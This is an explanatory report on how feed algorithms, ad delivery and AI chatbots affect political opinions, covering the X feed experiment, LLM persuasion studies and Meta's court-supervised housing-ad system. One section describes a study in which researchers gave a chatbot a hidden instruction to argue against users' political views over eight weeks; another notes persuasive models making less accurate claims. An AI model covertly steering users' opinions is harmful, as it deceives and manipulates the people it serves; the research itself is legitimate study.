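If the explanation is right, turning recommendations off has a limited effect, because a user who does so after years on the algorithmic feed would still see the accounts that the algorithm introduced. This limit would apply both to the off switch required by China's 2022 provisions and to the similar option that EU law requires from the largest platforms.

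### How well the X result holds up

The main result comes from 1,206 people who had chosen the chronological feed. They were slightly older, more likely to be white and college-educated, and heavier users of X than the other participants. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to make each starting group resemble the other on these traits, and the results held. But reweighting can adjust only for traits the survey measured. People who choose to avoid an algorithm may want more control over what they read, and may react differently when they lose it.

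The participants had probably seen the algorithmic feed before, since it is the default. The experiment therefore measured something closer to the effect of returning to the algorithm than of encountering it for the first time. The sample included no new users, who don't yet follow any accounts and could react more or less strongly.

Not everyone stayed on the assigned feed. About 85% of participants said they complied always or most of the time, and 89% of those who installed the browser extension were on the right feed. Noncompliance is unlikely to have created the effect, because it makes the two groups more alike and shrinks the measured difference. Dropout is a more serious concern in principle. Among people told to switch feeds, 22.7% left before the second survey, compared with 20.9% of those who could stay on their existing feed. Gauthier and colleagues recalculated the results under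 pessimistic assumptions about who had left and concluded that dropout did not explain them.

Republicans and independents also appear to account for nearly all of the average effect, while Democrats' views hardly moved. The sample was too small to test this difference reliably, but it would make sense if conservative posts mainly persuade people already open to them.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, accepts that X's algorithm caused users to shift toward conservative positions but doubts that the shift would be in the same direction elsewhere. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), he argues that an algorithm built for engagement amplifies whatever draws a strong reaction, which in the US in 2023 happened to be conservative content. An earlier study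 offers some support for this, as it found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-leaning content before Musk bought the company. The two findings don't establish whether anyone at X set out to favour one side.

### Experiments that re-rank the feed

A chronological feed differs from an algorithmic one in many ways, and the effects may cancel out. In the Facebook experiment, for instance, the chronological feed had more political content but less incivility. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing one feature of the feed at a time.

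In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension that intercepted X's algorithmic feed and moved posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party up or down before the user saw them. Stray and colleagues report that ten days with fewer such posts reduced affective polarisation by 2.1 degrees on a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 to 100.

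Stray and colleagues then extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X at once, with 9,386 US participants over six months around the 2024 election. They assigned people at random to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives:

- Two reordered posts to favour qualities such as compassion and reasoning. One of these also pushed down insults and moral outrage.
- One swapped in posts that defied stereotypes, such as a liberal figure taking a typically conservative position.
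- One replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- One added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

Together, the five feeds narrowed the gap on the thermometer by about 1.5 degrees. American polarisation has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, so the change is equivalent to reversing two and a half years of growth. The effect on the main index was 0.027 standard deviations. The feed that pushed down insults and outrage and the feed that added news each had a significant effect on its own. Participants grew warmer towards the other party but also cooler towards their own. Their support for political violence and their empathy for opponents did not change measurably.

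The result doesn't contradict the X experiment, which found no effect on polarisation. The figures that Gauthier and colleagues report imply a margin of error of about 0.035 standard deviations on their combined measure of partisanship and polarisation, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as 0.027.

The alternative feeds reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. A platform therefore cannot assume that a less divisive feed would reduce the time users spend there. Participants did report slightly worse experiences, mainly in the groups that got extra news or stereotype-defying posts. The full effect of such a change could be larger, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media on their phones.

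No published study appears to have repeated Gauthier and colleagues' design on X or tried it on another platform, but two papers from 2026 are indirectly relevant. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) examines what would happen if every user had a chronological feed, which an experiment on individuals cannot show. In its model, which predicts engagement rather than opinions, retweets fell by 1.5 per user on average but rose in about a third of the simulated cases.

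The other is a study of what X promotes, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *斯坦福大学研究* (2026) that 715 US users filled in a questionnaire about their values and let the researchers collect both of their feeds. Petrova (2026) reports in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* that the algorithm favoured posts at odds with the reader's values, and that left-leaning users got more of them. The researchers think this happens because people reply to posts that annoy them, and the algorithm then shows them more of the same. The study measured what people saw and did, not whether their opinions changed. But it suggests one way a feed could show Democrats more conservative posts without persuading them.

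### What X's source code revealed

X had released its ranking code in March 2023, before the experiment began. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) says the release opened the ranking system to public audit. The weights from that year indicated what X valued. For example, a user's report of a post counted for about −369, according to the newsletter *X just open sourced its algorithm*. But Gauthier and colleagues still had to collect posts from users' browsers to learn that the feed leaned towards conservative posts and away from news organisations.

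An invented example shows why the weights alone were not enough to work out how posts would rank. Suppose copying a post's link has a weight of 40 and a like has a weight of 1. A model predicts that Ben has a 0.01 chance of copying the link to an activist's post and a 0.05 chance of liking it, for a score of 0.45. For a newspaper's post, the chances are 0.002 and 0.08, for a score of 0.16. The activist's post ranks first, though neither weight refers to politics or newspapers. The ranking depends on predictions about Ben, which come from data that X does not publish.

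The 2026 releases describe the newer Grok-based system, from which X said it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The January release left out the weights, but Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added a file with its working weights on 13 August 2026, and that copying a link counts 40 times as much as a like. The release also covers bonuses for new authors and, as Pensler notes in *Auf GitHub*, the system that filters problematic content.

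When a company publishes the real weights its algorithm uses, outsiders can check some of what it says about itself. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* reports that, after the study of users' values appeared, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed that X had once set its algorithm to favour replies but said that this was no longer true. Anyone can now look up how much a reply counts, but nobody can tell from the published file how much angry content the change removed, because that depends on how users respond.

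The experiment shows that the 2023 feed moved opinions, but not which part of the system was responsible. The cause could have been the weights, the choice of candidate posts or a filter. An engineer who wanted to correct the tilt would need the code and the training data to find the cause, and then another experiment to learn whether the correction had worked.

Another problem with published code is that it may differ from the code on X's servers. In July 2026 Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase after a security review. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that he also promised to invite third parties to check that the running system matches it. Hutchinson points out in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (2026) that Musk's earlier offers of transparency fell short. An experiment that uses a browser extension doesn't depend on the published code matching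 the running system, because the extension records the posts that X actually put on the user's screen.

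## Experiments that compare targeting with wording

Platforms decide who receives a message, but whether it persuades those people also depends on what it says. Researchers have tried to measure how much targeting and wording each contribute, mostly through experiments on *microtargeting*, which means using data about a person or small group to choose or write a message for them.

Suppose a campaign wants a city's voters to approve a new tram line. Data about the voters can help it in three ways:

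- It can choose whom to reach, by paying to show ads to Ana, who is undecided, and not to Ben, who has made up his mind.
- It can match ready-made ads to people, by sending Ana one about shorter commutes and Ben one about clean air.
- It can tailor a message, by having an AI model write a new ad for Ana from her age, job and politics.

If a campaign does all three at once and gains support, it cannot tell which one helped. Druckman (2023), in *Persuasive Political Targeting*, called research on whether such targeting works "relatively scarce and scattered". There is much more research now, most of it on tailoring by AI models.

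### Matching ready-made ads to people

*Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested matching ads to people. The experiment had two stages, according to MIT News' *Study*. In the first, more than 23,000 people either watched one of many video ads for a policy or got only basic information about it. The policies were an immigration bill and a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The researchers used these people's answers to train a model that predicted which ad would work best on which kind of person. In the second stage, more than 5,000 people saw the ad the model picked for them, the ad that had done best overall, a random ad, or only the basic information.

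Matching ads to people on one trait, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best ad. Matching on more traits, up to four, brought no further gain. The benefit varied a lot between the two policies. The 70% is relative to the effect of the best single ad, which may be small. If that ad won over 2 people in 100, matching that was 70% more effective would win over 3.4.

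David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that matching ads to people is harder in politics than in commerce. Facebook can learn whether a person bought a product after seeing an ad and adjust its targeting. A campaign rarely learns whether an ad changed a vote, so it has less data to train its model on.

### Messages written for one person

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested tailored political arguments on 8,587 Americans. Participants first reported ten traits, including age, occupation, religion and party. OpenAI's GPT-4 then wrote arguments of about 200 words, each for one of four political positions, such as support for NATO. Some participants read a generic argument, some read an argument tailored to between one and nine of their traits, and some read an argument tailored to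 the same number of false traits. A control group read nothing.

The generic arguments raised support by 6.20 percentage points, the tailored ones by 4.83 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. The difference between generic and tailored arguments was not statistically significant. The reported significance level implies a 95% interval of roughly −3.6 to 0.9 points for the effect of tailoring, so tailoring may have made the arguments less persuasive and is unlikely to have added as much as one point. Tailoring to nine traits worked no better than tailoring to one.

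The wrongly tailored arguments did significantly worse than the generic ones, so tailoring with bad data could leave a campaign worse off than not tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have written for a stereotype of each group, which would put off the many members who do not fit it. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with these critics that their result does not show that AI can never personalise effectively. They had tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

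Experiments that tailored messages to psychological traits gave more favourable results. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that personalised messages from ChatGPT had a significant benefit in 20 of 33 tests. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) estimated that matching the style of political ads to readers' personalities would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. But they simulated that number from ratings of how persuasive the ads seemed, and people can find an ad persuasive without changing their minds. The same three researchers later worked on *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), which found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of personality-tailored ads.

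A conversation gives a persuader more chances to use personal information. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either another participant or GPT-4 online for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the set-ups, the opponent received six facts about the person, including age, education and political affiliation. The odds that people came to agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher when they debated GPT-4 with these facts than when they debated a human without them.

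That comparison changes both the opponent and the information. GPT-4 without the facts raised the odds by 21.9% over the human opponent, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the facts raised them by another 48.7%, for a combined increase of about 81% (1.219 × 1.487 ≈ 1.81). Salvi and colleagues originally reported this second increase as significant, but in September 2026 they corrected a calculation error and reported that it was not (*Author Correction*, 2026). Its 95% interval runs from −2.9% to 127.6%, so the facts may have had no effect or may have more than doubled the odds.

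The larger number, 81.2%, is still cited as if it measured personalisation alone. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which appeared the month after the correction, gives it as the gain over a persuader without personal data.

Argyle and colleagues (2025) ran two online experiments comparing ways for GPT-4 to argue against people's existing views. Neither personalised messages nor interactive chats changed attitudes more than a single generic message did, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026).

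### What makes an AI model persuasive

The largest study puts personalisation on the same scale as other ways to make a model more persuasive. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a position before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The average set-up moved people 9.4 percentage points further than a control group without a persuasive conversation. Various changes added to the effect:

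| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 (estimate) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies | 2.32 (open models) |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
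| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

Personalisation added only about 5% to the average effect. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods, including training on conversations labelled with the person's demographics and politics, and none added more than one point. By contrast, instructing the models to use facts made them 27% more persuasive, and post-training (further training after the initial training) made them up to 51% more persuasive.

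Most of the successful changes led the models to make more factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between set-ups. Accuracy often fell. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, because telling a model to make things up did not significantly change how persuasive it was.

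Newer models also differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven of them on two issues. The models shifted attitudes more than standard campaign ads did. Anthropic's Claude models were generally the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

### Reach multiplied by shift

All these experiments paid people to read or watch a message, or to talk to a model. They measure how far a message moves someone who receives it, but not how many people would receive it in ordinary life. The total effect depends on both:

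total effect = people reached × average shift

Here are some invented numbers for the tram campaign, where the shift is the net share of people reached who change their vote to yes:

| Method | People reached | Average shift | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute chat with an AI model | 2,000 | 10 points | 200 |
| Plain ad | 100,000 | 0.5 points | 500 |
| The same ad with 30% more persuasive wording | 100,000 | 0.65 points | 650 |
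| The plain ad with twice the reach | 200,000 | 0.5 points | 1,000 |

The plain ad has one-twentieth of the chat's effect per person, but it gains more votes because it reaches 50 times as many people. A survey experiment would rank the chat far ahead because every participant would complete a chat.

However, the number of people an ad reaches and its average effect on them are not independent. If the second 100,000 people were committed opponents of the tram, the ad might move them by only 0.1 points, and doubling the reach would gain 100 votes instead of 500. Better wording would then be worth more than wider reach. The example shows that a weak message can have more effect than a strong one if more people see it, but not how often this happens. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that it is unclear how many people would sustain effortful political discussions with an AI outside a survey.

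### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

A field experiment has measured both factors for a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. They secretly instructed one group's assistant to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening. The other two groups kept the ordinary assistant, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

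Persuading people about basic income should have been easy, because few Americans have firm views on it. In Tappin and colleagues' experiment, even random ads had changed opinions of basic income, while opinions of the immigration bill changed clearly only when people saw matched ads.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% interval that just touches zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point after the covert persuasion and about 21 points after the open conversation.

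Part of the problem was that, after five weeks, only a third of the covert group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to each user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had encountered the subject at least once. The researchers had changed distribution, meaning what the platform showed people, and kept the hidden instruction the same.

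But even with perfect reach, the hidden instruction would have had less effect than the open conversation. The instruction raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing its overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people who received an argument because of it. The open conversation's effect was about five times as large. Reach therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold difference between the two methods, and the strength of the message accounts for a factor of about five.

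Part of the fivefold difference is probably due to fading, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some covert arguments were weeks old. Among people whose chats offered an opening for the subject in the day before the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving an argument was 0.14, or two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Users in the top third for openings in earlier chats had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those in the bottom third, but were no more persuaded.

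A company could instruct its chatbot to argue harder or raise politics more often, but users might notice. Even with the restrained instruction, people in the covert group were more likely to call the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it. Outside auditors could also detect the change by asking the chatbot the same questions repeatedly and comparing its answers. Users also give a chatbot few chances to discuss politics. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis from September 2026 in which elections and voting made up about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude.

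### Political ads in real feeds

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the Meta experiments around the 2020 US election. Researchers removed all political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the last six weeks of the campaign. The samples included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For another random group on Facebook, the researchers removed only ads that advertisers had targeted using customer lists, records of website visits or lookalike audiences.

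Facebook users who kept their ads saw an average of 23 political ads a week. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout, donations or views of the candidates. The results rule out effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations on knowledge and polarisation, and larger than 0.024 on views of Donald Trump. Removing only the list-targeted ads cut political ads to about 10 a week and also had no significant effect after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

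The campaigns' choices explain part of this. Democrats and Republicans mostly saw ads for their own party, and undecided voters saw fewer political ads than decided voters. About 46% of the presidential ads that people saw asked for donations, and only 26% tried to persuade. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if campaigns aimed persuasive ads at undecided voters.

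Allcott and colleagues conclude that the ads had a minimal effect on the election at best, but could still have been worthwhile for the campaigns. A thousand showings cost about $25, and the results are compatible with a gain of up to 30 net votes for every $1,000 a party spent. An earlier estimate for television ads was six votes per $1,000. Allcott and colleagues add that ads may work better earlier in a campaign, or in races where voters know less about the candidates.

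Another campaign did target people it considered persuadable. Its $8.9 million social media programme urged people for eight months to vote for Joe Biden and against Trump. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) tested the programme in a field experiment with 2 million voters in five battleground states in 2020. Average turnout did not change. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people whom a model classed as leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those leaning towards Trump, although the second figure is no larger than its standard error. If both estimates are right, the effect of the ads depended on who saw them, and they helped Biden without changing average turnout.

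The most dramatic field evidence for targeting concerns ads that discourage voting. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) used software installed by about 13,500 Americans to record the ads they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election, then matched these people to official turnout records. The study counted ads that called for a boycott, gave false voting information, promoted third-party candidates or attacked a candidate from the viewer's own side. A disproportionate share of these ads went to non-white voters in mostly minority counties of battleground states.

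Turnout was 65.9% among people who saw suppression ads and 67.8% among similar people who did not, a difference of 1.86 points. For non-white voters in minority counties of battleground states, the estimated difference was 17.3 points, which would be a very large effect for online ads. The method cannot rule out other causes, because Kim and colleagues did not assign the ads at random. They argue that people do not choose which ads they see, and they adjusted for 35 traits, including past turnout. But ad auctions select people partly on predictions of their behaviour, which may reflect habits that also affect whether someone votes. Turnout did not differ significantly between people who saw suppression ads and people who saw no political ads.

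Allcott and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of political ads on Black or Hispanic users and on other users in 2020. But they studied all political ads together, so they could have missed a harmful effect from a few voter suppression ads.

### The case for distribution and the case for content

The best argument for focusing on distribution is that reach can vary far more than persuasiveness, since a platform can show an ad to nobody or to every user. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, instructions, training and personal data would be 69% more persuasive than their average set-up. A platform could have a larger effect by doubling the audience. Distribution can also affect opinions without changing the content. In the 2023 feed experiment, X's algorithm shifted opinions by selecting and ordering other people's posts, and Tappin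 and colleagues got a gain of up to 70% from existing ads.

The case for content starts with the fact that reach only multiplies whatever effect a message has. Facebook users saw political ads several times a day in 2020 without a detectable change in their views. In the chatbot experiment, people who saw the argument more often were no more persuaded, while one sustained conversation had a large effect. Persuasion may not require careful targeting either. LSE Impact Blog's *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (2025) argues that climate campaigns can shift public attitudes with broad appeals instead of tailoring messages to different people.

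In most of the careful comparisons, messages tailored with personal data were little more persuasive than a good generic argument. The evidence is strongest against the popular fear that an AI model with a file on each voter could write messages that few could resist. Whether reach matters more than wording is still unknown, because none of these experiments randomly varied both in a real feed. A platform could do this by writing two versions of an ad and randomly varying both the version and the size of the audience. Outsiders could vary the wording by buying ads, but the platform's auction would still decide who saw them.

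## Court supervision of Meta's housing ads

Ad buyers can measure the results of a platform's auction even though they cannot control it. An *external audit* is a test of a system by outsiders who see only its inputs and outputs. Journalists, civil rights auditors and academics used external audits, among other methods, to gather evidence that Facebook delivered ads unequally by race and gender. In 2022 Meta agreed to change how it delivers housing ads in the United States, under a federal court's supervision.

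### Audits with paired ads

The training centre's ad reached 700 men and 300 women, but those numbers alone could not show who was responsible. In a *paired-ad audit*, the auditor narrows the possibilities by buying two ads that differ in one respect but have the same targeting, budget and schedule. If the ads reach different kinds of people, the advertiser's settings cannot be the reason.

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues introduced the method in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), a study of Facebook. In the most extreme cases, their ads for lumber jobs reached a 90% male audience and their ads for supermarket cashiers reached an 85% female one, although both targeted the same people. They also ran ads with pictures so transparent that people saw only a blank, but software could still read them. The skew remained, so Facebook's software was probably classifying the pictures itself,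 not just learning from users' reactions.

Competition from other advertisers is another possible cause. If shops bid heavily to reach women, reaching them becomes expensive, and a cheap ad will be shown more to men. To account for this, auditors run two ads at the same time, aimed at the same people. Suppose the training centre advertises a welding course and a nursing course this way. Women make up 30% of the 1,000 people who see the welding ad and 45% of the 1,000 who see the nursing ad. Competition could explain why both figures are below half, but it can't easily explain the 15-point gap, because both ads faced the same rivals. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million tries.

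A platform could still answer that its welding ads reach more men because more men are qualified to weld. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) addressed this objection in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* by pairing ads for the same job at companies with different gender balances. One pair advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, where more are women. The two jobs require the same qualifications, but Facebook's audience for the Domino's ad still had a larger share of men than its audience for the Instacart ad. LinkedIn showed no such skew in the same test, so an ad auction doesn't have to produce it. The design rules out qualifications as the explanation but not interests, since men may have been more likely to click on the Domino's ad.

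In 2024 the same three researchers applied the method to race in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, which paired ads for public universities with ads for for-profit colleges. The study found that Meta showed the public universities' ads disproportionately to white users, according to Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*.

Meta does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so the auditors had to infer it. North Carolina publishes a list of its voters with their names, locations and race. As Imana and colleagues explain, an auditor can upload a list with only Black voters from some of the state's media markets and only white voters from the others. Meta reports how many times the ad was shown in each market. If 600 of 1,000 showings were in the markets where the auditor uploaded Black voters, 60% went to Black voters.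 Earlier audits then swapped the markets and repeated the test, in case location had affected delivery.

### The 2022 settlement

The government's case started before the first of these studies appeared. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint in August 2018 and charged Facebook with discrimination in March 2019. Facebook chose to have a federal court decide the charge, so the case went to the Justice Department. In June 2022 the Justice Department filed a lawsuit and a settlement on the same day, and the court approved the settlement six days later.

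The lawsuit relied on the Fair Housing Act, which bans housing discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status or national origin. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the department alleged that Meta let advertisers use these traits to target housing ads, that its tool for building lookalike audiences considered them, and that its delivery system used them to help decide which of the targeted people received an ad. The department alleged both intentional discrimination and *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice affects protected groups differently even if nobody intended it to.

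Meta had already tried to fix ad targeting under a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group. It restricted the targeting options for housing ads and replaced its lookalike tool with a modified version called Special Ad Audience. Sapiezynski and colleagues (2022) audited the modified tool and found its audiences were still demographically biased. An algorithm can approximate someone's race or sex from other information, so removing those traits from its inputs may change little.

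Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta stopped using the tool for housing ads and had to give the government 30 days to object to any new targeting option for them. The larger change was Meta's promise to build a system that would reduce differences between the people eligible to see a housing ad and the people who saw it. The promise covered sex and estimated race or ethnicity but not the other traits that the Fair Housing Act protects, so an ad that rarely reached families with children could still comply fully.

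Meta denied wrongdoing, and the settlement contains no finding against it. The company paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum but a trivial sum for Meta. The government's leverage came from the threat of a trial. If the two sides failed to agree on numerical targets for the new system, the settlement would lapse and the lawsuit would resume. They agreed on the targets in January 2023.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

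Meta named its new method the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Meta (2023) says the system is meant to make the audience that sees a housing, job or credit ad more closely reflect the audience eligible to see it. Meta also says that people's interests and activity can affect how ads are distributed among demographic groups even when advertisers cannot target by gender, age or postcode. This explanation fits the audits, but Meta presents the skew as a by-product of users' behaviour, while the government alleged that Meta's delivery system introduced it.

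The system starts by calculating an *eligible ratio* for each group:

eligible ratio = showings of all ads to eligible members of the group ÷ showings of all ads to everyone eligible

The count covers every ad on Meta's platforms over the previous 30 days, so people who see more ads have more weight. Suppose a landlord's ad is open to 1,000 women who each saw 600 ads in the past month and 1,000 men who each saw 400. The eligible ratio for women is 0.6, although they are half of the audience. VRS will steer their share of the showings toward 60%.

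Once the ad is running, the system calculates a *delivery ratio*, which is the group's share of the showings of that particular ad. It then compares the two:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Imana and colleagues give an example in which men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but men receive 0.4 of the showings and women 0.6. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. To match the eligible ratios, a tenth of the showings would have to go to men instead of women. The formula halves the sum because every showing moved from one group to another closes two gaps at once. (Statisticians use the word "variance" for a different quantity.)

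The calculation for race uses four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other. Because it adds up differences in percentage points, it can hide severe exclusion of a small group. Suppose a group with an eligible ratio of 0.09 receives no showings, and another group receives the excluded group's entire share. The variance is ½ × (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.09, or 9%, which is within the settlement's looser threshold of 10%.

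VRS reduces variance by changing bids in the ad auction. Suppose the landlord bids 10 for a click, and the other numbers match the earlier auction for Ana and Ben. The ad scores 0.25 for Ana and 0.15 for Ben, and each has a rival ad that scores 0.20, so only Ana sees the landlord's ad. If VRS multiplies the bid for Ben by 1.6, the score becomes 16 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.21, and Ben sees the ad too. VRS can also multiply the bid for Ana by 0.7. The ad's score for her then falls to 7 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.19, and she no longer sees it.

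A machine learning model chooses whether to raise or lower each bid. It receives the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's race or gender. The advertiser never learns that VRS changed a bid or what the change cost.

Meta takes gender from users' profiles. It assigns a person to a racial group if the estimated probability that they belong to it reaches 50%. Mistakes in these assignments can make a skewed audience look more balanced. Suppose two groups have eligible ratios of 50% each, one receives 65% of the showings, and Meta misclassifies 20% of each group as the other. The true variance is 15%, but Meta would measure the larger group's share as 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.59, for a variance of 9%, and the ad would pass.

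### The targets and the reviewer

The settlement measures success by *coverage*, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is within a threshold. The targets rose in three steps during 2023, according to a letter to the judge from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023). For race, the coverage target at a 10% threshold rose from 72.2% in April to 81.0% in December for ads shown more than 1,000 times.

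Meta reported its results every four months to a reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse. The figures for May to August 2024 come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024):

| Measure and threshold | Target, ads with at least 300 showings | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 showings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender variance, 10% or less | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
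| Gender variance, 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race variance, 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race variance, 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, but 14.5% of the ads with more than 1,000 showings still had a race variance above 10%. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, a department official promised to ensure that VRS "addresses and eliminates" discriminatory delivery, but the department had agreed to more modest targets.

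Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid its fees, and the Justice Department agreed to the choice. Companies under review commonly pay for the review, and the settlement excluded anyone who had worked for either side on the matter. The evidence Guidehouse received is a more serious problem. For each housing ad, Meta supplied the total number of times the ad was shown to each demographic group, along with its own calculation of variance. Guidehouse recalculated the coverage from these totals and got exactly the same percentages as Meta on all eight measures.

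That match rules out arithmetic errors, but if Meta's totals had been wrong, both sides would have got the same wrong answer. Guidehouse also created artificial data to test how Meta samples users, estimates race and calculates variance. These tests could reveal a faulty method, but not a false count of how often ads were actually shown.

Guidehouse also checked whether Meta's methods might make the results look better than they were. Meta estimates the eligible audience from a sample of about 6,000 users, though the sample was sometimes smaller. It leaves out some showings, for instance when it doesn't know a user's sex or location. It also adds random noise to the totals for race, a technique called *differential privacy* that makes it harder to work out anything about an individual. Guidehouse concluded that Meta had beaten its targets by more than the small samples and missing showings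 could have added to coverage.

Imana and colleagues object that the reviewer runs no test ads and receives no data on costs. They also doubt that the noise is necessary, because the method for estimating race from a surname and postcode is public and the data goes only to a reviewer who is presumably bound to secrecy. Meta can attribute any discrepancy that an outsider finds to the noise. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, called in 2023 for "adversarial audits" fully independent of the company.

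The settlement allowed a tougher review. Guidehouse could request more information if it considered it necessary, and the court would decide if Meta refused. But the request had to concern the targets, which did not cover cost or the number of people reached. Enforcement was also slow. If Meta missed a target, it had to explain why and describe a remedy. The parties could start a formal dispute only after two misses in a row, and the government then had to allow at least 60 days of talks before asking the judge to act.

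### An outside test of the system

Imana and colleagues adapted the paired-ad method to find out what VRS did to real ads. They ran the same ad twice, once with VRS and once without it. Meta appears to apply VRS automatically to any ad the advertiser declares as housing. Declaring a real housing ad as something else would have broken Meta's rules, so the researchers declared ads for other things as housing.

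The researchers used six ads: two for universities and one each for a hair product, golf, insurance and financial services. For each ad they ran three pairs to measure race and three to measure gender, for a total of 36 pairs. Each ad had a budget of $20, ran for 24 hours and was shown about 1,500 times on average. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter list, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women.

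VRS reduced racial variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 ads tested for race, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Gender variance needed less correction because it was already under 5% in 15 of the 18 cases.

The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads that ran under VRS. This makes the result partly circular, since those ads will tend to be close to their own average. A separate check reduces this concern. Black users made up 42% of the average delivery and about 43% of the uploaded voters Meta had matched to real accounts. If VRS had been shifting delivery towards some other mix, the two figures would probably have differed more.

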